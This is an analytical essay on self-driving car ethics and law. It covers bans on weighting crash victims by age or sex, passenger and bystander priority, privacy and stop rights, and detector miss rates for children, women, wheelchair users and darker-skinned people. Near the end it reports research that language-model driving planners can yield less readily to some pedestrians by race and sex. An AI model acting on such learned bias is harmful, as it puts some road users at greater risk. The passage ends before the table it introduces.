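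### Type, exposure and trait

The law must therefore distinguish three kinds of fact. The first is a person's role in traffic, such as cyclist or pedestrian, which most people take up and leave several times a week. The second is physical exposure, which includes the speed and angle of an impact and whether the person is inside a car. The third is personal characteristics such as age, sex and disability, which stay with people wherever they go. The ban targets this third kind, and its rationale fits it best, because people with a disfavoured trait face the extra risk on every journey.

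A wheelchair indicates both a type of road user and a personal characteristic. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that a car must detect, alongside motorcycles and pedestrians. A car that could not recognise wheelchairs would be dangerous, since it would predict their movements badly. But a wheelchair is also strong evidence of a disability, which the German commission would count as part of a person's physical constitution.

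Proxies such as height and gait raise the same difficulty. A slow, uneven walk suggests that a person is old, but also that they will need longer to cross, so a good driver would wait. Germany's traffic rules already require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children and older people, which nobody could do while ignoring every sign of age.

It seems better to restrict how the planner uses facts about people than which facts it uses. The planner may use gait to predict where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, but not to estimate which of two pedestrians is more likely to die and then steer towards the sturdier one, because gait would then be a proxy for age. Similarly, a car may use height to work out whether a parked van could be hiding a child, but should not treat a short person's life as worth more or less than anyone else's.

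Using height to estimate injuries is a borderline case. The height of a car's bonnet affects which part of a pedestrian's body it strikes, so a shorter person may suffer different injuries from the same impact. An engineer could call this physical exposure. But if the estimate helps the car choose between two people, it favours or disfavours children and, on average, women. A strict reading of the ban should exclude this use, and a developer who disagrees should at least have to tell the approval authority.

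A rule that lets a car use personal characteristics to predict movement, but not to choose victims, is much easier to enforce in some cars than in others. If prediction and planning are separate components, engineers can supply gait to the first and withhold it from the formula that scores outcomes. A single network that turns pixels into steering has no such separation, and it may learn to respond to a stoop or a school uniform even without age labels. To check for this, an inspector would have to compare how the car behaves towards figures that differ only in the suspect feature.

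Hölzer offers some reassurance, pointing out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. The ban therefore costs manufacturers little today. Evans and colleagues were more optimistic in 2020, when they listed age and gender among the features that a car's software could detect. If they turn out to be right about future cars, it will help to have settled the rule before anyone has built a product that depends on breaking it. (A car can also treat groups unequally because it detects some of them less well, which is a separate problem from weighting.)

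### Grading people's claims

Evans and colleagues describe the alternative most explicitly. Under their ethical valence theory, everyone near the car has a claim on its behaviour, and the more severely a collision would injure someone, the stronger their claim. Each person also has a valence, a grade for how much society would want the car to honour that claim. A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its passengers against everyone else. They present the theory as a "what if" study and do not recommend any particular setting.

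Evans and colleagues' sample ranking, based on age and road-user type, puts young pedestrians highest, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They based it on studies suggesting that Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. They tried two profiles in a simulation where a car carrying a young person and two adults must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so puts the passengers at severe risk. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless doing so puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

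| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car runs over the child and the egoistic one drives into the wall, because every option exceeds the threshold for severe risk and each profile switches to its exception. This result is a reason for caution about thresholds in this field, since few people who chose "altruism" from a menu would expect the car to protect them rather than a child. It does not refute the theory, because one could write better profiles.

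The theory has two advantages. It makes the grading of people visible, whereas a network trained on human driving might grade them without anyone noticing. It also separates the severity of an injury from the social value placed on the victim, as the 80-year-old's case requires. Evans and colleagues observe that age can affect both a victim's fragility and the esteem in which the victim is held, and they warn designers not to confuse the two. Their own injury estimate for pedestrians does not account for age. It uses a single threshold of 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for everybody, which they list as a weakness.

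They also acknowledge the conflict with Germany's rule 9, which they say would seem to exclude all categories except circumstantial ones such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Removing age from their ranking leaves pedestrians above passengers, which is fairly close to what EU law already permits. The theory can therefore still be used to organise decisions under the ban, but it would no longer follow public opinion about whose life matters more, as it was meant to. Whether that is a loss depends on how much one values that opinion.

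### Whether the public should choose

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the lawyer Lando Kirchmair argue that the law should settle these choices after a broad public debate, rather than leaving manufacturers to settle them in private. As Hölzer describes it, their method gives a policy more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. If the result is unclear, the method uses human rights to decide.

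Paulo and Kirchmair apply this to age. The public is divided, since visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young while most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment. Ethical theories also disagree. Kantian ethics forbids any distinction by personal features, whereas a utilitarian would tend to save younger people because they have more life ahead of them. Human rights include a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions, so the car should ignore age. Paulo and Kirchmair thus reach the existing rule by a democratic route, which should reassure anyone who fears that public choice would lead cars to sacrifice older people.

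Still, a tie-breaker is weaker than a non-negotiable limit. If public opinion and moral theory had both favoured the young, there would have been no tie to break. Hölzer also credits the proposal with a gatekeeper function, and Paulo and Kirchmair say that preferences which violate human rights should concern us. But if human rights can override a clear majority, the public chooses only among the options that those rights allow. This arrangement is sensible and quite close to Germany's, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about numbers.

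Paulo and Kirchmair want the law to protect larger groups over smaller ones, and they suggest that public support for this may be the most important finding of their book. They cite Bigman and Gray as showing that only 17.9% of people chose equal treatment when numbers were at stake, while 81.6% wanted to save more lives. Hölzer found the figures reversed in the study's supplementary material, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If Hölzer is right, the evidence for a stable public preference is much weaker than the book suggests, although people's forced choices in the Moral Machine still favour saving more lives. A democratic case for a rule about numbers would need better surveys, but the case against weighting by age or status does not depend on surveys.

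### Rare dilemmas and ordinary driving

Many engineers find this discussion exasperating, because a car that can see two people clearly enough to compare them can usually brake for both. Hölzer argues that braking should be the default and swerving the exception. A swerve is justified only if the system can predict the result well, and a car that leaves its lane or the road may meet other traffic, lose grip or roll over. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking, does not cause another collision and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

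Braking in the lane is a good answer to most trolley cases, because the car picks nobody out by age or status and an inspector can check that it brakes. Lin's reply, according to Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014), is that an algorithm for unavoidable collisions raises ethical questions however rarely a car uses it. That is true, but regulators have limited time and might reasonably spend it on more common dangers. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* argues, more practically, that a car built only to avoid crashes cannot choose a path when every path is likely to cause casualties. Braking by default gives the car a rule for such cases, but somebody still has to adopt that rule beforehand.

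The better reply to the objection is that cars also shift risk between people in ordinary driving, outside dilemmas. A car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road can pass closer to the cyclist or closer to the oncoming traffic, and each choice moves a little risk from one to the other. No single pass is likely to hurt anyone. But if a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, and an update that brings its cars slightly closer adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision each time, about ten more cyclists will be hit each year, even though no car faced a dilemma. Bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some off-road vehicles, also shift risk from the vehicle to the pedestrian. Hölzer notes more generally that a system could reduce the total number of crashes while moving danger from passengers to vulnerable road users.

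Personal characteristics could matter here too. A learned planner might leave older cyclists ten centimetres less room, perhaps because they rode more steadily in its training data. Equality law might offer a remedy, but point 2.1.1.1 probably would not, because it applies to unavoidable risks and is in the part of Annex II on emergencies. The part on normal driving requires the system to give the highest priority to protecting human life, but it does not ban weighting by personal characteristics. The car could have waited behind the cyclist, so the risk was avoidable, even if one could argue that every overtaking manoeuvre involves alternative risks to life. The German provision is similarly limited to unavoidable harm, so both laws are strictest about situations that a car will hardly ever face.

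Legislators could close this gap by extending the ban to all driving, so that a planner could never give people less protection because of a personal characteristic. They would need an exception for extra care, so that cars could still slow down for children. The exception would need limits, because a car that moves over to give a child more room moves closer to whoever is on the other side. Slowing down avoids this problem in most traffic, since it delays the passengers without putting anyone else at more risk.

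## Other rights proposed as fixed limits

The texts that forbid cars from weighting people by personal characteristics also contain other candidates for fixed limits, from the priority of human life over property to a passenger's power to stop the car. Nearly all protect rights that the law already recognises. But the law protects some of these rights much more firmly than others, which affects how a developer could build them into a car.

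### Absolute and qualified rights

The rights in the European Convention on Human Rights differ in the exceptions they allow. Article 3 bans torture, and lawyers call this ban absolute because it allows no exceptions, even in an emergency. Article 2 prohibits killing but lists a few exceptions, such as force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence. Article 8 protects private life, but lawyers call this right qualified because a state may interfere with it when the law allows it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Courts assess whether the interference is proportionate to that aim.

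A planner could treat an absolute right as a hard constraint, and a right with listed exceptions as a hard constraint with conditions. A qualified right is more like a penalty whose weight a judge sets afterwards in each case.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that a modern constitutional state reserves absolute bans for borderline cases, such as the torture of people in custody. It expected trade-offs in all other cases. Yet it also classified any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as wrong without exception. It used a comparison with airbags to explain how companies could still sell such vehicles. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce such risks. The commission's absolute judgment applies to a death after it has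 happened, so a programmer cannot implement it.

Christoph Lütge, a member of that commission, later helped to write guidelines for the car industry. In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) list the rights at stake, including life, liberty, data protection and equality, and conclude that no technology or policy can maximise all of them for everyone at once. That is true, but respecting a right does not have to mean maximising it. If rights only banned certain actions, a car could respect them all by staying parked. Conflicts arise mainly because people also have claims to things such as a ride or protection from someone else's driving.

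### Human life before property and animals

Few people would object to Rule 7 of the German commission, which applies once a dangerous situation has become unavoidable. The car must then accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person, as far as the technology allows. For example, it may not hit a cyclist to avoid damage to itself, or swerve round a dog into a pedestrian.

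The commission itself raised two hard cases. A car might spare a pedestrian by ramming a road tanker and causing an oil spill, or by doing damage that brings down a city's power grid. These cases are a problem if the rule ranks the things a car might hit. If it ranks the resulting harms, a blackout that stops hospital equipment counts as a harm to people, and the rule does not favour causing it. But the car would then have to foresee consequences far beyond the crash, which the commission thought was not yet feasible. It kept the simple version because the rule was workable and would prevent the most harm in most cases. This seems right, since a planner allowed to hit people to protect infrastructure would be acting on very poor estimates.

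Small risks put more strain on the rule. Suppose a dog runs into the road, and hard braking carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that the driver behind will hit the car and be hurt. Under a strict priority for people, the car must run over the dog. The commission wanted highly developed animals to come before simple property damage once the car can rule out personal injury, but a car braking in traffic can never quite rule it out. Read literally, the rule would protect dogs only on empty roads. (Deer are different, because hitting one can injure the people in the car.)

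The European Commission's requirement that cars give human life the highest priority in ordinary driving has the same problem. If protecting life always came before every other goal, no car could drive faster than walking pace. Both rules need a level of risk below which the car may consider other goals.

### Bystanders

The German rule against distinguishing between victims also prohibits people involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. If a lorry veers towards a self-driving car and the car's only escape is a pavement where somebody is standing, the car must stay on the road, even if it is carrying four passengers.

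Some people are hard to classify as involved or uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement is uninvolved and an oncoming motorist is involved, but a cyclist creates some risk, though much less than a motorist, and a six-year-old in the back seat did not choose to be in the car. A planner can't judge each person's responsibility in half a second, so a workable rule would probably depend on where people are. It could forbid the car from driving at anyone on a pavement or at a bus stop to escape a danger on the road.

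The German commission also describes a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing. A human driver could risk killing them or drive over the cliff. The commission doesn't say which the car should do. It says a car's user has no duty to die for others, but it also forbids sacrificing uninvolved people, which the children may well be. These positions could be reconciled if "sacrifice" meant only redirecting a danger towards someone who would otherwise have been safe. The car would then brake in its lane and would not have to drive over the cliff, but it might still kill the children, who were safe until it arrived. The commission's demand for defensive, anticipatory driving would protect them better, since here it means approaching a blind bend slowly enough to stop.

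*Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021), by France's national committee on digital ethics (CNPEN), makes no recommendation on dilemmas, partly because the committee considered it meaningless to speak of a car's "decision to kill" when designers have fixed its algorithms in advance. The options it lists include random choice, explicit rules in legislation, and software that does not treat dilemmas as a special case. Only explicit rules could guarantee the bystander any protection. A car choosing at random between the lorry and the pavement would mount the pavement half the time.

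### People outside and inside the car

Point 2.1.1.2 of the EU regulation's Annex II forbids the car from putting the lives of people inside it ahead of the lives of those outside. Manufacturers have a motive to favor passengers, because passengers are their customers.

Checking compliance is harder than it looks. Suppose a car must hit either a wall, with a 5% chance of death for each passenger, or a pedestrian, with a 15% chance of death for the pedestrian and none for the passengers. The planner multiplies each passenger's risk by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the lower score:

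| Passengers | Weight per passenger | Score for the wall | Score for the pedestrian | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | wall |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | pedestrian |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | pedestrian |

The planners in the second and third rows hit the same pedestrian. The second-row planner breaks the EU rule because it counts its passenger four times, while the third-row planner arguably complies because it counts every life equally. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see how each planner scores outcomes, or repeat the test with different numbers of passengers. If the pedestrian were on the pavement, the German rule on bystanders would forbid both planners' choices, so it protects people outside the car more than the EU rule does.

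A manufacturer could rank pedestrians above passengers without breaking the EU rule, although that might conflict with the German refusal to make a car's user die for others. The European Commission's 2026 amendment on automated parking left the rule's wording unchanged. When a car parks itself with nobody inside or carries only goods, the rule does not apply because there are no passengers to weigh against people outside. The priority of life over property applies instead, and the car should wreck itself rather than hit anyone.

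A regulator can also look at how risk falls on different groups over thousands of journeys. In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission made twenty recommendations on driverless vehicles, which, in CNPEN's summary, include a statistical distribution of risk in dilemma situations. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, makes a related proposal that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

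Suppose a fleet prevents 100 deaths a year overall but causes 3 more among motorcyclists. The draft principle might allow this because of the word "disproportionate", if 3 deaths are considered proportionate to 100. In explaining the principle, the Department for Transport states that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule out this fleet. Motorcyclists would have good reason to ask for that stricter wording. Either version would also be slow to enforce, since the department expects early British fleets to be too small to establish with statistical significance whether they meet a numerical safety standard.

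### Traffic law and the police

The EU regulation requires a car to comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in and to interact safely with police officers, road workers and emergency crews. The British draft specifically includes temporary restrictions such as roadworks and diversions. These rules forbid a car from speeding, running a red light or driving past an officer's raised hand.

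Sometimes, though, a driver has a good reason to break a traffic rule. If a child runs out, a car may be able to miss the child only by crossing a solid white line into an empty lane. The regulation also requires the car to steer or brake to avoid foreseeable collisions, so a car that stayed in its lane would break one requirement to obey another. More often, the obstacle is a parked delivery van, and a car that could never cross a solid line would wait behind it until the driver came back. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

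The EU's expert group recommended revising traffic rules, according to CNPEN's summary. For predictable cases like the van, revising the rules is better than leaving developers to decide which laws their cars may break. An exception has to be narrow enough to test. It could let a car cross the line only to avoid hitting somebody or to get around a blockage in its lane, and only while its sensors have a clear view of the whole stretch of road it needs.

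The European Commission's regulation requires cars to store a record of an intentional lane crossing, with the reason where appropriate, only if the crossing happens within 30 seconds before an event such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an abandoned lane change. Other crossings can go unrecorded, so if an update made a fleet cross lines more often just to save time, the change might not show up in these records.

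Police instructions need a different sort of exception, because anyone can buy a reflective jacket and pose as an officer. Stopping for an impostor usually causes only a delay, although a robber could exploit this, whereas following an impostor's directions could take the car into oncoming traffic. A car should therefore obey a signal to stop almost without question, but check that the way is clear before obeying a signal to go.

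In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. The cars needed to recognise a closed road and stay out of it. That did not require anyone to weigh one right against another, and better-worded exceptions would not have helped.

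### Privacy

Two of the German rules concern data. Rule 15 lets vehicle keepers and users decide whether anyone may pass on or use the data their vehicles generate. Under Rule 13, fully networked, centrally controlled traffic is ethically questionable if it cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users. CNPEN asked for studies of how to anonymise such data and when to destroy it. A strict right to privacy would forbid a company from selling a record of someone's journeys or using its fleet to follow a person around a city.

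A fixed limit protecting privacy could not forbid filming, because a car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them and can't get their consent first. The EU regulation also requires a view of the cabin in cars that rely on remote assistance, so that staff can assess what is happening there. A privacy limit therefore has to govern what happens to the recordings.

*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes a 2025 hit-and-run investigation in Los Angeles that used video from a Waymo car with a clear view of the crime. Critics complained that the authorities were turning the fleet into a mobile surveillance platform. During protests against immigration raids that year, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police could use the cars' footage, though there is no evidence that police did so.

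Waymo has since presented itself as a defender of privacy. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company will challenge, limit or reject police requests that lack a valid legal basis such as a warrant. This policy may harm victims of crime. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found from police records that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars in the Phoenix area go unsolved. Officers repeatedly asked for video that never arrived, while Waymo said it generally requires a warrant or court order.

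That is a real drawback, but the police can still go to a judge, who is well placed to decide whether a particular crime justifies the intrusion. A qualified right is supposed to work this way. However, the arrangement rests on company policy, which Waymo could change.

According to EVWire, a burglar in San Francisco used a Waymo car to get away, and police obtained a warrant for the account details and footage. By then the company no longer had the video from inside the car, and the faces filmed outside were blurred. Deletion protects privacy more strongly than a warrant requirement does, because no later court order can undo it. For the same reason, the deadline for deletion deserves public debate. EVWire reports that Waymo does not disclose how long it keeps footage.

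### Disabled passengers

Self-driving cars could give much more freedom to people who cannot drive, and both the German commission and CNPEN count this among the cars' main attractions. The EU's expert group recommended preventing discrimination in access to services. Such a rule would forbid a company from turning away a blind passenger with a guide dog, or letting a car leave while somebody is still getting in.

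A self-driving car has no driver to fold a wheelchair, fasten the straps or walk a passenger to the door. CNPEN therefore recommends human assistance for those who need it, but acknowledges that this has to be weighed against the advantages of automation. A company could put an attendant in every car, but it would then need a worker for each car, as a taxi service does.

Disability law usually combines a firm duty with a flexible one. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities prohibits discrimination on the basis of disability and requires "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. A company may not reject a wheelchair user for being disabled, but the number of cars that must have ramps and the longest acceptable wait depend partly on cost.

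Access can also conflict with obeying traffic law. Suppose a blind passenger is going to a clinic, and stopping outside the entrance is illegal. A car that treats the parking rules as a hard constraint might leave the passenger 80 metres away, across a side street. A human taxi driver would probably pull up at the door for thirty seconds. A city could solve this with an explicit exception for dropping off disabled passengers, whereas a general instruction to be helpful could lead the car to stop illegally for everyone.

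### The power to stop the car

The European Commission's regulation requires that passengers be able to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the car brings itself to a safe stop. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have a way to get out once the car has stopped. These rules would forbid a company from carrying passengers onward against their will.

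A passenger may ask to stop in a tunnel or on a level crossing, where stopping at once could be fatal. The regulation therefore has the car stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, that takes at least 24 metres and three and a half seconds. Finding a safe place may take far longer, so passengers have a right to an orderly stop but cannot insist that it be immediate.

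Lütge and colleagues argue that a car that drives itself only within stated conditions should let people take over the driving only when this does not undermine its safety mechanisms. They see no need for this option in a car that can drive itself everywhere, partly because offering it might exclude passengers who cannot drive. These are good reasons not to require a steering wheel, but they do not count against a stop button, which a child or a blind person can use.

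In July 2026, Waymo ended a ride in San Mateo, California, that the passengers apparently wanted to continue. Two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Police told Neuman that Waymo's systems detected the behaviour and that the company then disabled the car and called them. The car stayed in a parking lot until officers arrived, according to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). The police released the teenagers to their parents.

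CNPEN had recommended that a car's locks and movements follow the user's wishes, unless public authorities request otherwise within a specific legal framework. Waymo acted before any such request, so it would have broken this rule. But the rule seems too strict, because a taxi driver whose passengers appeared to be shooting out of the window would also stop and call the police. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar comparison to Neuman, likening the cameras to a driver's rear-view mirror.

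Whether the teenagers could leave matters more. A police spokesperson said they "had every right to exit the vehicle" but did not. If Waymo had locked them in or driven them to a police station, a private company would have been detaining people because its own software had flagged them as suspicious. A fixed limit should prevent that but still let the company end a ride.

### Which limits could be absolute

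Most of these rights contain one part that a developer could make absolute and another that has to give way sometimes. They can be sorted by the parts:

| Kind of limit | What it could cover |
|---|---|
| Absolute | No extra weight for passengers' lives; no driving at people on a pavement to escape a danger on the road; no refusal of passengers because they are disabled; no locking passengers in a stationary car |
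| Fixed, with stated exceptions | Life before property and animals, above a set level of risk; traffic law, except to avoid hitting someone or pass a blocked lane; stopping on request, once the car reaches a safe place; no footage for police without a warrant |
| Balanced | How long to keep footage; how many accessible cars and attendants to provide; how far risk may rise for one group when it falls for others |

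The absolute limits govern how a developer scores outcomes, which plans the car may adopt and how the company treats its passengers, so they largely avoid the problem of risk. They are also modest, since a car could comply with all four and still drive dangerously.

A legislature can do the balancing instead of the car. It can weigh privacy against the needs of the police, decide that footage may be kept for 30 days, and require the software to delete it on the thirtieth day without exception. It can set the number of accessible cars in the same way. For the individual car, such a rule is as firm as an absolute limit, although the legislature can still revise it.

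The stated exceptions are the hardest to protect from later training because, like a cap on estimated risk, each depends on how the car's software classifies its surroundings. For example, if cars may cross a solid line when their lane is blocked, an update that made the software quicker to classify a lane as blocked would lead them to cross the line to pass slow cyclists as well as parked vans.

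## When the car sees some people less well than others

A planner can obey a ban on weighting people by age and still endanger children more than adults, because it can only protect the people the perception software has detected. Suppose that on a dark road the software reliably detects an adult from 24 metres away but a child only from 15. The car is travelling at 58 km/h (16 metres per second), takes half a second to react, and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It therefore needs 24 metres to stop. It stops just short of the adult but hits the child at 43 km/h, although the planner applied the same rule to both.

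Researchers study this problem by testing detectors, which are neural networks that draw a box around each person in an image and give each box a confidence score. They compare these boxes with boxes drawn by hand, and usually count a person as found if the two boxes' overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of people the detector did not find.

### How an average hides a group

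Imagine a developer whose target is to miss no more than 5% of pedestrians. Adults are 90% of pedestrians and the detector misses 4% of them. Children are the other 10% and it misses 14% of them. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.6% + 1.4% = 5%.

The detector meets the target even though it misses children 3.5 times as often as adults. Among 100,000 pedestrians, it would miss 3,600 adults and 1,400 children, so children make up a tenth of the pedestrians but 28% of the misses.

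Retraining can make this worse while the average improves. If the next version misses 3% of adults and 20% of children, the overall rate falls to 4.7%, and a developer who watches only that figure will think the update made the car safer. Small groups are the easiest to overlook, because a detector could miss every member of a group that makes up one in a thousand pedestrians and raise the overall rate by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

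### Children, women and darkness

The gap for children is real, at least in research models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two annotators judged whether each pedestrian looked like a child or an adult, and male or female. They kept to fairly easy cases, labelling only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The average miss rates of the eight detectors were:

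| Group | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 22% | 42% |
| Children | 44% | 68% |
| Men | 20% | 37% |
| Women | 20% | 40% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. The overall gap was 19.67 percentage points in this first version and 20.14 in the version that a software engineering journal published in 2025. The gap remained when Li and colleagues discarded up to four fifths of the adults to check whether the scarcity of children in the test images (591, against 19,524 adults) was distorting the comparison. In the later version, rain raised the miss rate by about 11 points for both age groups, so the gap barely changed.

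Much of the gap probably comes from size. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. A car will therefore probably notice a child later than an adult, as in the example of the dark road.

These miss rates are for single images, so they don't mean that a car would fail to notice 44% of children. A car receives many images a second and may find in the next one somebody it missed in the last. But the misses aren't independent, since a child who is hard to see against a dark hedge will still be hard to see a tenth of a second later. Converting these miss rates into a crash risk requires knowing how long the misses last.

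The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. A detector called PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 17 points. Faster R-CNN missed only 7% of adults and 28% of children, so its gap was wider, at 21 points, and it missed children four times as often as adults. A parent should still prefer Faster R-CNN, because it missed less than half as many children as PRNet did.

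### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than its publicity suggests. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well eight models detected lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in American street images. It scored the models by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. When the box a model drew around a person had to match the hand-drawn one closely, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under the usual, looser standard, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models were finding both groups about equally well but placing the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people, which could still matter if a car uses the box to judge where somebody is standing.

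The main test included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their score for this group could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would require about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. But the gap under the strict standard appeared in every model they tried, which supports their finding.

The first version of Li and colleagues' study seemed to provide stronger evidence because the detectors missed darker-skinned people an average of 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of this gap. Both missed exactly 38.78% of darker-skinned people, while YOLOX missed 8.08% of lighter-skinned people and RetinaNet missed 10.76%. The other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point.

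In the later version, the overall gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant. YOLOX now misses slightly fewer darker-skinned than lighter-skinned people in dry weather. Two differently designed networks are unlikely to miss exactly the same share of a group by chance, so a mistake in processing the original results is a plausible explanation. Li and colleagues also retitled the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel* and now emphasise children, and women at night.

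The original claim had already spread. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* gives the 7.5% figure and blames training images that show too few people with dark skin. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the finding. Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had made for the same American images, so the second academic study does not independently confirm the first. A gap might still exist in some detectors, but finding out would take new images and many more people.

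### Posture and wheelchairs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested how pose affects pedestrian detection, using eight detectors and about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. It was 3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, which is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. A hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by about 21 points. Parked cars hide these joints, and they hide more of a child than of an adult.

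Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with fewer misses overall generally had smaller gaps between postures. In Li and colleagues' study, however, the two most accurate detectors had wider than average gaps between children and adults, so developers can't rely on better overall accuracy to close every gap.

A person in a wheelchair never has a walking pose, so detectors might do worse on wheelchair users too, and campaigners believe they do. In Giles (2026), *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, the artist and programmer Joseph Wilk says that wheelchairs "are often mis-categorised as bikes", though he gives no figures. The disability-rights organisation DREDF (2022) describes anecdotal evidence that detectors have trouble with people who do not move as the training data would suggest, such as a woman who uses her feet to push her wheelchair backwards.

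Measurements are scarce because the usual test images don't identify wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau note in *PMMA* (2026) that the main public driving datasets, including Waymo's, don't separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. An older collection has more than 17,000 images of people with and without such aids, but according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), it covers only indoor places such as hospitals.

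Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, and trained seven detectors on the footage. The best had an average precision of 49.5% across nine categories. Missed people lower this score, but so do inaccurate boxes and confusion between similar categories, such as a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person pushing an occupied one. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, and the volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, so they may not move as experienced wheelchair users do.

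In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 photographs to test whether software can tell types of wheelchair apart, so that vehicles can accommodate them. Their models did well on clear images but worse on strongly blurred ones. None of these projects measured how often a moving car fails to detect a wheelchair user, which a regulator would need to know.

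### Cars with lidar and radar

The detectors in the studies of age, skin tone and posture used camera images alone. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which do not need daylight. Detection gaps caused by poor lighting should be smaller in these cars, but those caused by size may persist, because a child reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance.

Extra sensors can also cause problems. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research in which detectors that combined ordinary and thermal cameras coped poorly with new data because their training data was unbalanced. The paper itself studies what happens after detection. Human drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians depending on race and sex, and language models that make driving decisions can reproduce this bias. A car might therefore yield less readily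 to some people even if it detects everyone equally well.

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, says in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* that manufacturers do not release details of their detection software. Zhang is still "quite sure" that their software has the same biases, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. This is a reasonable guess about a simple camera system, but a weaker one about Waymo, which trains its own network on all three kinds of sensor data.

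Some indirect evidence comes from ordinary cars with systems that brake for pedestrians when the driver does not. Streetsblog San Francisco's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports a study in which such systems, already on sale, still struggled in the dark. Crash records could eventually show whether driverless fleets protect some groups less well, but only after the cars had hit enough people to make the pattern visible. Companies could publish miss rates by group much sooner.

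### A maximum for every group, or equal rates

Regulators could replace the overall target with one of two rules. A per-group limit sets a maximum miss rate that the detector must meet for each group. An equal-rate rule limits the difference between groups' miss rates. Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculate this difference by subtraction, which gives 14 − 4 = 10 points in the example of adults and children. The table applies both rules to that detector and four possible updates, keeping children at 10% of pedestrians and allowing a difference of 1 point under the equal-rate rule.

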